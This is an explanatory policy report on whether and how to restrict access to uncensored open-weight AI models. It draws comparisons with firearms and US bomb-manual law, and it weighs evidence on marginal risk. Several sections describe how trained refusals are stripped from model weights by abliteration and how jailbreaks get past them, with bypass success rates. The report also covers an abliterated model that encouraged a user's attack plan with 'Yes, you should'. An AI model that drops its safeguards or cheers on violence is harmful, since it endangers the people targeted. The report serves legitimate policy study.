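# Regulating access to uncensored AI models: the comparison with weapons and explosives guides

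## What is an uncensored AI model, and what would restricting access to it mean?

An uncensored AI model is a language model built or altered to refuse far fewer requests than ordinary models. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they take in text and produce text in reply. The companies that run those chatbots train them to refuse requests for help with, say, a bomb or a phishing email, but an uncensored model will usually answer. Several thousand uncensored models are in circulation. Most are free, and many run on an ordinary laptop.

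Security analysts and essayists have called for limits on access to uncensored AI models since at least 2025, and members of the US Congress began to voice alarm about the models in 2026. Some proposals draw on how the law treats weapons or instructions for making explosives. Proposals usually aim to limit casual access, which requires no special skill, effort, identity check or stated purpose. The effectiveness of any such rule depends on how refusals are built into a model and whose computer it runs on.

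### How a model learns to refuse, and why the lesson can be undone

A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns incoming text into a reply. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report of May 2026, compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. A fairly short program uses the weights to calculate which fragment of a word should come next, then repeats the calculation for the next fragment. The program is much the same from one model to another, so models differ mostly in their weights. A full set of weights is a large file.

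Training sets the model's numbers, or weights, in two broad stages. The developer first adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage in almost any style, but it has no settled habit of answering questions or declining to. The developer then trains it on examples of good and bad replies, many of them written or graded by people, until it follows instructions and refuses some of them. The tendency to refuse is in the same weights as the model's grammar and chemistry, not in a separate list of forbidden subjects.

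Many companies also add filters, separate programs that screen what goes into the model and what comes out. Trained refusals and filters together make up a model's safeguards. The filters stay on the company's machines when somebody else runs the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published some. Anyone who has the file can change the numbers in it, including those that produce refusals. Developers add the tendency to refuse by adjusting these numbers, and further adjustment can remove it. Akerman, a law firm, told clients in May 2026 that safety alignment in these models is "a removable feature, not a structural property". Removing it used to require an expert, but according to the NPR report, software now does most of the work.

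Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, says that one of the most valuable unsolved problems in AI safety is how to build refusals that nobody can remove without ruining the model. He knows of no open-weight laboratory that has convincingly shown a solution in public. Adam Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, which studies how terrorists use technology.

### Four things that share a name

Reporters and politicians use "uncensored", "unaligned", "jailbroken" and "abliterated" more or less interchangeably, and the words cover at least four different things.

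One kind of uncensored model is a base model that never learned to refuse. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish recalls in AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024) that Meta released LLaMA 1 only as a base model, with no version tuned to follow instructions. A casual user would find such a model awkward, because it may well respond to a question with more questions. A law that covered only models whose safeguards someone had removed would miss base models, which never had those safeguards.

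Most of the debate concerns models that have been altered to stop refusing requests. The most common way to alter the weights for this purpose is called abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". Sources define "uncensored" differently. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) applies "uncensoring" to any technique that deliberately removes refusals from a model's weights. NCITE (2026), a counter-terrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha with funding from the Department of Homeland Security, distinguishes uncensored models, which are less likely to refuse, from abliterated ones, which have no guardrails. The broader sense is more useful for discussing access, because someone looking for a model that answers will accept either kind.

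Removing a model's refusals also changes its other behaviour somewhat, and nobody can say in advance exactly how. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, gave the same prompt to the original and abliterated versions of two models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen. The abliterated versions bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also gave longer justifications and used fewer words of doubt. The same operation made Gemma less confident and Qwen more so. People who sell altered models nonetheless like to describe the operation as clean. Abliteration, a Californian start-up that removed the refusals from a Chinese open-weight model in August 2026, advertises that the model's other abilities "carry over unchanged", as Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

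A developer can also tune a model for a harmful purpose, for example by training it on scams or malicious code. Such models seem to be rarer than their reputation suggests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes criminal services that write phishing emails and attack code, and some of these services run on uncensored versions of legitimate models. 10a Labs found the same setup in the hacking tools it examined, where the instructions and application design were malicious but the underlying model was a general one. The NPR report mentions that hosting sites can limit access to models built for "harmful purposes". A restriction in those terms would cover a model trained on fraud but not a general-purpose abliterated model.

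Jailbreaking, in the strict sense, means tricking an ordinary model into answering without changing its weights. Users have disguised requests as poems or buried them in academic prose, but often they don't need a disguise. GNET, a network of researchers on extremism and technology, describes tests from February 2026 in which the security company Alice got dangerous answers from leading models through ordinary conversation. In Hadley's tests of 27 models, the models answered 17 percent of requests when the stated reason was an explicit wish to do harm, and 42 percent when only that reason was changed to research. A company that detects jailbreaking on its own service can retrain the model or close the account, but it can do neither for an altered copy on someone else's laptop.

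"Unaligned" is probably the most misleading of the labels. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals people intend for it, so an unaligned model sounds like one with bad aims of its own. Abliterated models mostly just do what the user asks, such as writing a birthday invitation. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, told NPR that an AI model is a tool, like a search engine.

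Unlike a search engine, an uncensored model can also encourage its user to act. NCITE reports that at a demonstration in Washington in September 2026, a congressional staff member obtained a step-by-step plan for a terrorist attack from an abliterated model and then typed "Should I do this?" The model replied, "Yes, you should". Samuel Hunter, who directs academic research at NCITE, told NPR that such encouragement worries him more than the information does, especially when the user has no other company. The encouragement looks more like extreme agreeableness than malice, but an isolated and angry person may not notice the difference.

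### Hosted and local use

A hosted model runs on a company's computers, and people use it over the internet. Every request passes through those computers, so the company can log it, link it to an account, screen it, or refuse further service to the sender. The company can also switch off the whole model. *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) recounts how Anthropic shut down access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 after the US government placed export controls on them.

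A local model runs on the user's own computer, without a provider monitoring its use. It needs no account and, once downloaded, no internet connection. The file generally comes from a model-hosting site such as Hugging Face, where people upload models for others to download. It is often a compressed, smaller copy that someone has repackaged for ordinary computers. The Strategist's *Uncensored AI models pose an urgent risk to global security* (2025) notes that free programs let people with no technical background start a model within minutes. NCITE calls the resulting conversations untraceable by anyone, including law enforcement. That is true for anyone monitoring from outside, but police who have seized the computer may be able to read the conversations if the chat program saved them.

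Size still limits who can run a model to some extent. Hadley notes that a model with 2.8 trillion weights is too large for home hardware, but that this barrier disappears once somebody with bigger machines offers the model as a service. Some companies already host uncensored models. Abliteration is one, though a spokesperson told Wright that its models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. Venice.ai, which 10a Labs examined, charges for uncensored models by the amount of text. The Strategist found services that advertise low refusal rates, promise to keep no records of requests and accept cryptocurrency. Such a company could log, check and block requests as well as OpenAI can, but has chosen not to. A law could require it to do so, at least if the company is within its jurisdiction.

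### Who wants restrictions

The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, published one of the earlier calls to restrict access in May 2025. The article describes the dangers of uncensored models but acknowledges that deleting them from public sites is "largely symbolic", because copies continue to circulate through file-sharing networks and private forums. It still concludes that "these models can't be recalled, but access can be constrained", and says governments and companies should raise the barriers through policy, regulation or community norms, without specifying which barriers.

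Miessler (2026) gives the reasoning for such an argument in *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*. Handguns and fentanyl are available all over the world, he writes, but shops don't stock them beside the groceries because society wants some friction between an impulse and an act. He accepts that models without limits will exist, and he wants open models to be as good as any closed one, but he objects to models without limits becoming the norm for billions of people. Because his argument is about what most people use by default, it can succeed even if every determined person gets around the restrictions.

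Others want to treat the models as weapons outright. Also in May 2025, Lee (2025), in *Should We Treat Open-Source AI Like Digital Firearms?*, posted a draft declaration on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It sets out five principles:

- no release of a model without a framework for accountability and traceability
- recognition that a release is irreversible, and so not ethically neutral once harm becomes plausible
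- safeguards in proportion to a model's capabilities
- no use in places that lack minimal governance
- rules fit for "weapons, not widgets" where a model has the power to manipulate or deceive

Lee suggests several measures, including a treaty council under the United Nations, traceable fingerprints in large models, and national licences for using any model above a safety threshold. Lee, then about to graduate from a university in Seoul, asked for criticism, but the post received no comments and a score of −3. The main difficulty with the proposal is one Lee observes in the post, that the authorities can track, license and revoke firearms but nobody can retract a model after release.

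Lanzos's February 2026 essay, *Frontier open-source and open-weight LLMs should be heavily regulated*, opens with a call for a ban but ends by proposing milder measures, namely licensed access, controlled distribution, mandatory evaluation and accountability. Lanzos cites as precedents the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons and the export rules for chemical precursors. The essay mentions children once, in a remark that people lock up weapons and keep dangerous products out of children's reach. Like Lee, Lanzos is concerned with the most powerful models. Models in casual use tend to be much smaller, and 10a Labs found that people who make uncensored models concentrate on sizes that suit laptops and home graphics cards. A threshold high enough to cover only frontier models would miss most of these.

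On 22 April 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and NCITE held a closed-door demonstration of jailbroken AI models for members of the US House. The committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reprints Politico's account. The presenters used American and foreign models, whose names they concealed. In research that they showed to reporters, users had asked a "censored" and an abliterated model to plan an attack on that summer's America 250 celebration in Washington that would harm as many people as possible. The censored model refused, while the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. Members also typed their own requests, and the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Gabe Evans of Colorado said that models without safeguards had answered questions such as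 how to make a nuclear bomb.

Andy Ogles of Tennessee was struck by how many of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf", which he said made it more likely that the wrong person would get hold of one. In a later video he spoke of "kind of the black market", though the files are on public websites. NCITE (2026) quotes Hunter as calling the trip the most impactful experience of his 20-year career, and in September the centre returned with a larger team to repeat the exercise. Security professionals reacted more calmly. In *The Threat Congress Just Saw Isn't New*, written for a company that sells AI security, Bluhm (2026) argued that a threat practitioners already knew about had come to public attention.

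The demonstration showed that such models answer, and do so quickly. Neither account of it describes anyone checking whether the answers were correct or comparing them with what the same people could have found through a search engine. The demonstration therefore gave little idea of the marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. Neither account mentions a member proposing a particular rule.

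There are detailed proposals to restrict minors' access, but they concern ordinary chatbots. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* reports that Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, asked a Senate subcommittee for proper age verification to keep everyone under 18 off such services. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill of October 2025, would ban "companion" chatbots for minors and require age verification. Townhall reports that the Judiciary Committee advanced it by 22 votes to 0. The CHATBOT Act would instead make companies offer family accounts that let parents control their children's use, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). The British government plans to bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play, according to the law firm CMS (2026). The Algorithmic Bridge's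 *AI Apps Need a Higher Minimum Age* argues for an age limit on ChatGPT itself, like those for driving and drinking.

All of these rules assume that a company offers the chatbot. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS ACT* (2026), another bill, even refers to the "provider of an AI chatbot" in its definition of a chatbot. A fifteen-year-old with a model on a laptop has no provider in the ordinary sense. *False GUARD*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, predicts that barring teenagers from mainstream chatbots would make unmoderated open-source models more attractive to them. In *The coming war against local LLMs*, Alec Muffett, a critic of restrictions, foresees a campaign against models on home computers that will combine appeals to child protection and anti-terrorism.

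### The possible controls

"Restricting access" can mean anything from a line of text on a download page to criminal penalties. The table lists the main options, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Control | What it would require | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Warning labels | A notice that the model lacks safeguards | Hosted services, model-hosting sites, uploaders |
| Age checks | Proof or an estimate of age before use or download | Hosted services, and hosting sites if the law covers downloads |
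| Identity checks | A verified name, perhaps with a stated purpose | The same companies, and through them every adult user |
| Licences | Official permission to use or supply a model | Users or suppliers |
| Duties on hosts | Screening of uploads or customers, removal of some models | Hosting sites and companies that run models for others |
| Bans on distribution | An end to publishing or passing on the files | Uploaders, hosting sites, private individuals who share copies |
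| Possession offences | Deletion of any copy, on pain of prosecution | Everyone who has the file |
| Limits on releasing weights | Tests or approval before publication, or no publication | Developers |

Labels and checks need somebody to apply them, which hosted services can do. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, limits sensitive content if so, and lets an adult correct a mistake with a selfie. Age assurance is the general term for any method of checking or estimating a user's age before giving access. More than 20 US states already require it of pornography sites, according to CSMaP's *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, mostly where at least a third of a site's content is pornographic. Legislators chose that measure with pictures and video in mind, and it is poorly suited to a model, which is a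 file of numbers.

Identity checks take away adults' anonymity, but they can help a provider decide who should receive dual-use information, which is knowledge that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A pharmacologist and a poisoner may ask the same question about a toxin, and a provider that cannot tell them apart will sometimes refuse the pharmacologist and help the poisoner. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes answering such questions only for verified users. The scheme suits hosted models because it requires a provider between the user and the model.

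Lee would require a licence to use these models, while a rule like the one for gun dealers would require a licence to supply them. Duties on hosts would apply only to companies. Hadley wants these duties to cover model-hosting sites and firms that run open-weight models for paying customers, which could check anyone making large-scale use of a model stripped of its safeguards. A ban on distribution would also cover private individuals, such as a student who gives a friend a copy on a memory stick.

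A possession offence makes it a crime to have something, whether or not the person uses it. It is the only control in the table that applies directly to a copy already on a home computer, unless a licence requirement extends to private use. Nobody quoted above explicitly asks for a possession offence, though Lanzos's opening call for a ban could be read that way.

Limits on releasing weights come last because they take a model away from everyone, including careful users, before anyone has misused it. Hadley does not oppose open models, but he wants developers to try to remove their own safeguards before publication and report the results. If a very capable model fails this test, he thinks a controlled release, or no release, may be right. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the EA Forum, proposes tighter restrictions where a decision is harder to reverse and the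 demonstrated risk is greater, so publishing weights would face a stricter test than offering the same model as a service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of any advanced model. When the Trump administration considered limits on open-weight models in July 2026, most of the AI industry opposed them in an open letter that the chip maker Nvidia organised, according to Masnick (2026) in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*.

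## How much danger does an uncensored model add?

The demonstration in Congress did not settle how much danger uncensored models add. Estimating this marginal risk means comparing the harm expected if people have the model with the harm expected if they don't.

A would-be bomber without an uncensored model still has search engines, libraries, forums and ordinary chatbots whose refusals often fail. Most experiments, however, compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. They therefore measure how much AI helps in general, which is probably more than removing a model's refusals helps.

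To add much danger, a model must also be able to answer well. Abliteration makes a model less likely to refuse, but it doesn't teach the model any chemistry. A small abliterated model may answer every question about nerve agents and get most of the answers wrong.

### A worked example

The number of extra successful attacks in a year is roughly the number of people who would try, multiplied by the change in their chance of success. Multiplying that by the deaths per successful attack gives the expected extra deaths. All the inputs in this table are invented and only illustrate the calculation.

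| | Crude explosive | Biological agent |
|---|---|---|
| People who try each year (invented) | 100 | 5 |
| Chance of success without the model (invented) | 30% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of success with the model (invented) | 33% | 2 in 10,000 |
| Extra successful attacks a year | 3 | 0.0005, or one every 2,000 years |
| Deaths per successful attack (invented) | 2 | 100,000 |
| Extra expected deaths a year | 6 | 50 |

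Doubling the number of people who try, the change in their chance of success, or the death toll per attack doubles the result, so each input's importance depends on how far it could realistically change. In the explosives column, nearly a third of attempts succeed without the model. Even perfect instruction could only raise that to 100 percent, which would mean 70 extra attacks and 140 deaths. The number of people who try is not close to any limit, and it has the most influence on this column's result.

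For the biological agent, the chance of success starts close to zero, so it has much more room to rise. If a better model raised it to 1 in 100, the same five people would carry out about one extra attack every 20 years, and the expected toll would rise from 50 deaths a year to almost 5,000. The toll rises because attacks are more likely to succeed, and the rise is so large because each attack would kill so many people.

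The two columns call for different policies. An age or identity check might reduce the number of people who drift into making a crude bomb. It would do little to stop five determined people, and the danger they pose depends mainly on how capable the best downloadable model is.

The calculation so far assumes a fixed number of people, but a model could also persuade more people to try. Each additional person adds their full chance of success, rather than just the increase from better instructions. Ten extra bombers, each with a 33 percent chance of success, would add 3.3 attacks a year, slightly more than better instructions add across the original hundred.

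### How willing the models are

Altered models answer most of what ordinary ones refuse. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reported that they complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests on average, compared with 18.8 percent for unaltered models. Bahrad Sokhansanj, an engineer at Drexel University, had DeepSeek R1 draft the requests and then edited them. A second AI model sorted each reply into one of seven categories, including gibberish, several kinds of refusal, and partial and full compliance. The 74.1 percent includes both partial and full compliance.

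A month later, the author revised the figure for the journal version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025). He sorted 300 replies by hand and compared the verdicts of several AI judges with his own. On whether a model had complied, the first version's judge matched his verdicts 89.0 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5 matched them 99.7 percent of the time. With GPT-5 as judge and a set of 50 requests, 20 altered models complied at an average rate of 80.0 percent, compared with 19.2 percent for five unaltered models. The later figure is better, although the only human check on it was the author's own.

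Neither figure is a rate of dangerous answers. A few vague sentences with no real guidance counted as partial compliance. Some requests tested Chinese rules on matters such as social stability, and unaltered models also answered those requests fairly often. In the category closest to this report's subject, harmful instructions, which included phishing scripts, compliance rose from practically zero to more than 75 percent.

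How often a model complied had little to do with its size. Some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as often as models with 70 billion, so a laptop user can run a model that refuses no more often than a much larger one. But the AI judge assessed only whether a reply complied, not whether its recipe was correct.

Some ordinary models already refuse few harmful requests. In July 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, assessed the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks (CAISI, 2026). An abliterated copy, one with its refusals removed, would be little more useful for that purpose than the original.

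### How able they are: the case of GLM-5.3

The strongest evidence on ability concerns hacking. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3, and about two weeks later it published the weights. Anthropic's security researchers then tested how well the model builds exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model significantly increases what malicious actors can do.

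*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that researchers had GLM-5.3 try 410 times to exploit known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It produced a complete exploit in 50 attempts (12 percent). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability, produced 56. On a second test, with 100 tasks drawn from open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 percent of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero.

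Even a 12 percent success rate can be useful to an attacker, who can try again and needs only one success. Attempts are also cheap. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. At Z.ai's prices, the run would have cost $20.40.

These were tests on isolated machines, and an up-to-date browser no longer has the known flaws. But in one session, a researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention, and it found several previously unknown flaws. The model combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

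The researchers also tested three ways around the model's refusals in a simulated world, with 50 trials of each. Two simple methods that don't change the weights worked in 64 and 92 percent of trials. After the team altered the weights, the model complied in all 50 simulated attacks. On a wider set of clearly harmful requests, the altered model still refused between 2 and 12 percent, down from more than 90 percent before. It did no worse on science questions.

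If a plain cover story already works 64 percent of the time, altering the weights adds at most 36 percentage points of compliance in this test. Most of the danger came from publishing a capable model with weak safeguards, and abliteration removed the remaining safeguards.

Vonk, who generally argues for running models at home, notes that Anthropic sells closed models and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. That commercial interest is a reason to want a second opinion, which CAISI gave in September. It described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but rated it clearly below the best American models.

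Few casual users could run the full GLM-5.3 because it needs data-centre hardware, though anyone can rent that. GLM-5.3-Flash is closer to something people could run at home. jyn (2026), in *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, puts the necessary hardware at roughly $5,000 to $15,000. A criminal gang could easily afford this, though it would be expensive for a curious teenager. jyn also reports that a group had already published an altered copy within about a week.

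The same ability helps defenders, so an estimate of marginal risk has to subtract their gains. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects alongside the launch, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends largely on whether they fix flaws faster than attackers find them.

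### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In its assessment of 17 September 2026, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models on a combined measure of hacking ability, Vonk reports. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1 percent, against 100 percent for the leading American model. On the harder ExploitGym, it scored 9.4 percent against 44.4 percent. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, so its percentages look much higher than Anthropic's count of complete exploits.

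The gap with leading American models depends on the task. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat two of those models at finding known vulnerabilities, scoring 84.5 percent on the CyberGym test, but trailed both at exploiting them. The latest comparison outside hacking is a little older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June, about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December.

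These figures describe the largest open-weight models. Models that run on an ordinary laptop are weaker, so the four-month gap may not apply to them, which matters to people worried about casual access.

A developer may not foresee a dangerous ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai deliberately rewarded GLM-5.3 during training for finding security flaws. The model's skill at exploiting flaws grew faster than the company intended, and its ExploitBench score was more than double the previous version's.

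The short gap between closed and downloadable models gives defenders a little time. Anthropic used its head start to let selected organisations search critical software for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000. Because the gap is short, tests on today's closed models are also a fair forecast of what anyone will be able to download in several months.

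### Whether models help novices in the laboratory

A biological attack requires laboratory skill as well as information, so a test on a screen can't settle how much a model helps. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, therefore tested novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the 76 in the other could use only the internet.

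The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had no human guidance and had to work out which methods and materials to use. Their five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in. The researchers arranged for the models' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, to be switched off. This makes the trial more like a test of an uncensored model, although any refusals trained into the weights would have remained.

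Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference is well within what chance could produce, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Smaller measures mostly favoured the model group. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of that group succeeded against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and on 21 of them the model group had the higher completion rate. Pooling the evidence, they estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success at a typical such task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

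The doubling in the worked example is within that range, but the estimate is for one laboratory task. An attack would take many such tasks, and a small advantage at each could compound into a large one. However, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and the trial did not test whether a model could help someone acquire the equipment without drawing attention, or spread an agent afterwards.

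The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biosecurity problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also outperformed experts who had used only the internet.

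Together, the two studies suggest that by early 2026 models had made the planning much easier but the hands-on work only slightly easier. I would not rely on the second finding for long. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and by CAISI's measure GLM-5.2 has since matched a model from December 2025. Anyone can now download a model that is probably more capable overall than the ones those 77 people had.

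Neither study covered chemical weapons or explosives, so neither supplies a value for the first column of the worked example.

### The library objection

The most common objection to restricting uncensored models is that the facts are already in libraries and on the internet, so a model that repeats them adds no danger. Weidmann's comparison of an AI model to a search engine points to this objection. The usual reply is that a model, unlike a book, can answer follow-up questions and tell a reader what went wrong, at any hour.

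The laboratory trial tested almost exactly this, because both groups had the internet but only one could ask a model questions. The reply was correct for growing cells, where participants got usable step-by-step instructions and needed fewer attempts. It was not correct for molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), where the models often supplied wrong sequences and reagents, and the model group requested the correct materials no more often than the other group. A model can correct a novice's mistakes only when it is right, and a novice is poorly equipped to notice when it is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

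The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway gives some support to each side. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect responsible, had money, trained chemists and access to the published chemistry. It still failed to make the nerve agent pure enough or to spread it effectively, and it killed 13 people, far fewer than it had hoped. Having the instructions was plainly not enough. But impurity and poor dispersal are practical problems that a competent adviser might help solve, and future models may be able to provide that help.

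The objection is strongest for crude explosives, which take few steps to make and for which instructions have circulated for decades. It is weakest for hacking, where the model does the work itself and the user's own understanding matters much less. A search engine can find a description of a browser flaw, but GLM-5.3 wrote the exploit. A similar change may be under way in biology, since models working alone in Zhang's study often did better than the novices using them.

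### Misuse on record

There is little public evidence that people have used uncensored models for serious harm. Michigan Public reports that the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found a message in a pro-ISIS chat room from someone who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. The message is a boast about research, and there is no sign of an attack. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for a program that removes refusals. Several people on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography.

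The criminal services that Lin and colleagues studied are better documented, but they concern fraud and hacking more than physical violence, and their quality is uneven. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a threat analyst said that attackers could now build such tools themselves by running GLM-5.2 locally. Another interviewee said that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs found in real use weren't very good.

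The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that by 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (relayed in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does weaken predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators seldom learn which program an attacker used, especially if it ran on the attacker's own machine.

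Cases involving mainstream chatbots are a separate matter, though politicians often mention them together with uncensored models. Michigan Public reports that people have used popular chatbots, despite their safeguards, to plan mass violence and to make sexual images of children. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* opens with the September 2026 revelation that someone had used Anthropic's Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. These cases show that refusals fail, but they are not direct evidence about uncensored models. If anything, they lower the estimate of marginal risk, because they show what people can get without an uncensored model.

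The two sets of cases are hard to compare, however, because companies can look for misuse of their hosted models, while misuse of a local model is discovered only when the user talks or the police seize the computer. The short list of known cases involving local models is therefore weak evidence that the true number is small.

### Encouragement as a separate harm

An uncensored model can encourage a user's plan as well as supply information, so the objection that the same information is available in libraries does not address the whole danger. Samuel Hunter of NCITE told NPR about the "bubbly persona" of some abliterated models, which respond to a bomb plot with words such as "Oh, what a great idea to create this bomb".

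In the worked example, encouragement from a model would raise the number of people who try. It could do so even if every technical answer were wrong, and a small model on a laptop might encourage people as effectively as a large one. The worry about casual access therefore applies more to encouragement than to advanced hacking or biology.

The evidence on encouragement is much weaker than the evidence on willingness. Hunter describes demonstrations in which researchers or congressional staff typed the requests, not cases in which a model moved someone to act. Fafuła's finding that abliterated models expressed less doubt is suggestive, but it concerned bets, not violence. Neither source shows how often an uncensored model encourages violence or whether that encouragement changes what people do.

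The evidence on adolescents consists mainly of accusations against products other than uncensored models. Parents have accused chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves, and Megan Garcia's testimony concerned a hosted chatbot. These cases give good reason to take emotional influence on teenagers seriously, but they do not show how much more harm a model without refusals would do, because the companies behind these chatbots could have added or improved safeguards.

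## Can a model be treated like an explosives guide?

The United States mostly doesn't ban bomb manuals, although people who compare uncensored models to them often assume that the law does. Federal law punishes people who pass on instructions in order to help a violent crime. British law can punish someone just for having the text. The European Union's main rules on homemade explosives restrict the chemicals used to make them. Publishing or downloading an ordinary uncensored model would probably break none of these laws, although saving its answers about making explosives could break the British one.

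### American law: the purpose, not the text

The best-known manual is *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a book of recipes for drugs and explosives that William Powell wrote at 19 and Lyle Stuart published in 1971. Powell later disowned it and in 2013 asked for it to go out of print, but he didn't own the copyright. Investigators kept finding copies. The US Department of Justice (1997), in a report to Congress on bomb-making information, noted one in the home of a man who had murdered a federal judge with a bomb. Another bomber had consulted the book and similar texts, which were available in a police academy's library.

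Congress ordered that report after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. Within hours of the attack, someone had posted instructions for a similar bomb on the internet. In a quick search of the Library of Congress, the department's staff found at least 50 publications largely about making such weapons, and a single website listed more than 110 texts. Some respectable publications also carried instructions, and a bomber in Topeka, Kansas, admitted copying a device from a *Reader's Digest* article about a murder investigation.

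Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on distributing information about making explosives when the distributor "intends or knows" that someone will probably use it for a crime. The Justice Department thought this too broad, because anyone who publishes such information, even in an encyclopaedia, can foresee that some unknown reader will misuse it. It drafted a narrower version. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) recounts that the Senate repeatedly backed the idea, but negotiators from the two chambers kept removing it from bills. In 1999, Congress passed a text close to the department's draft.

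That law is section 842(p) of the United States Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. A prosecutor has to prove three things:

- **An act of instruction.** The accused taught or demonstrated something, or distributed information by any means, including the internet.
- **A weapon.** The instruction concerned making or using an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction. The last term includes chemical and biological weapons.
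- **A guilty state of mind.** The accused either intended the instruction to help a federal crime of violence, or knew that the person receiving it intended to use it for one.

Sharing bomb-making instructions can be a crime even if nobody builds a bomb. Guilt depends on what the person sharing them intends or knows, so a chemistry teacher and a terrorist could hand out the same page and only the terrorist would be guilty. The maximum sentence under the United States Code's *§ 844. Penalties* is 20 years, twice the maximum for dealing in explosives without a licence.

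The law does little to limit casual access. In August 1996, two boys in Massachusetts, aged 11 and 14, badly burned themselves trying to make napalm on a kitchen stove with instructions from the internet. Whoever posted the instructions may have had no crime in mind. Section 842 bars people from giving explosive materials to anyone under 21 but sets no age limit for information.

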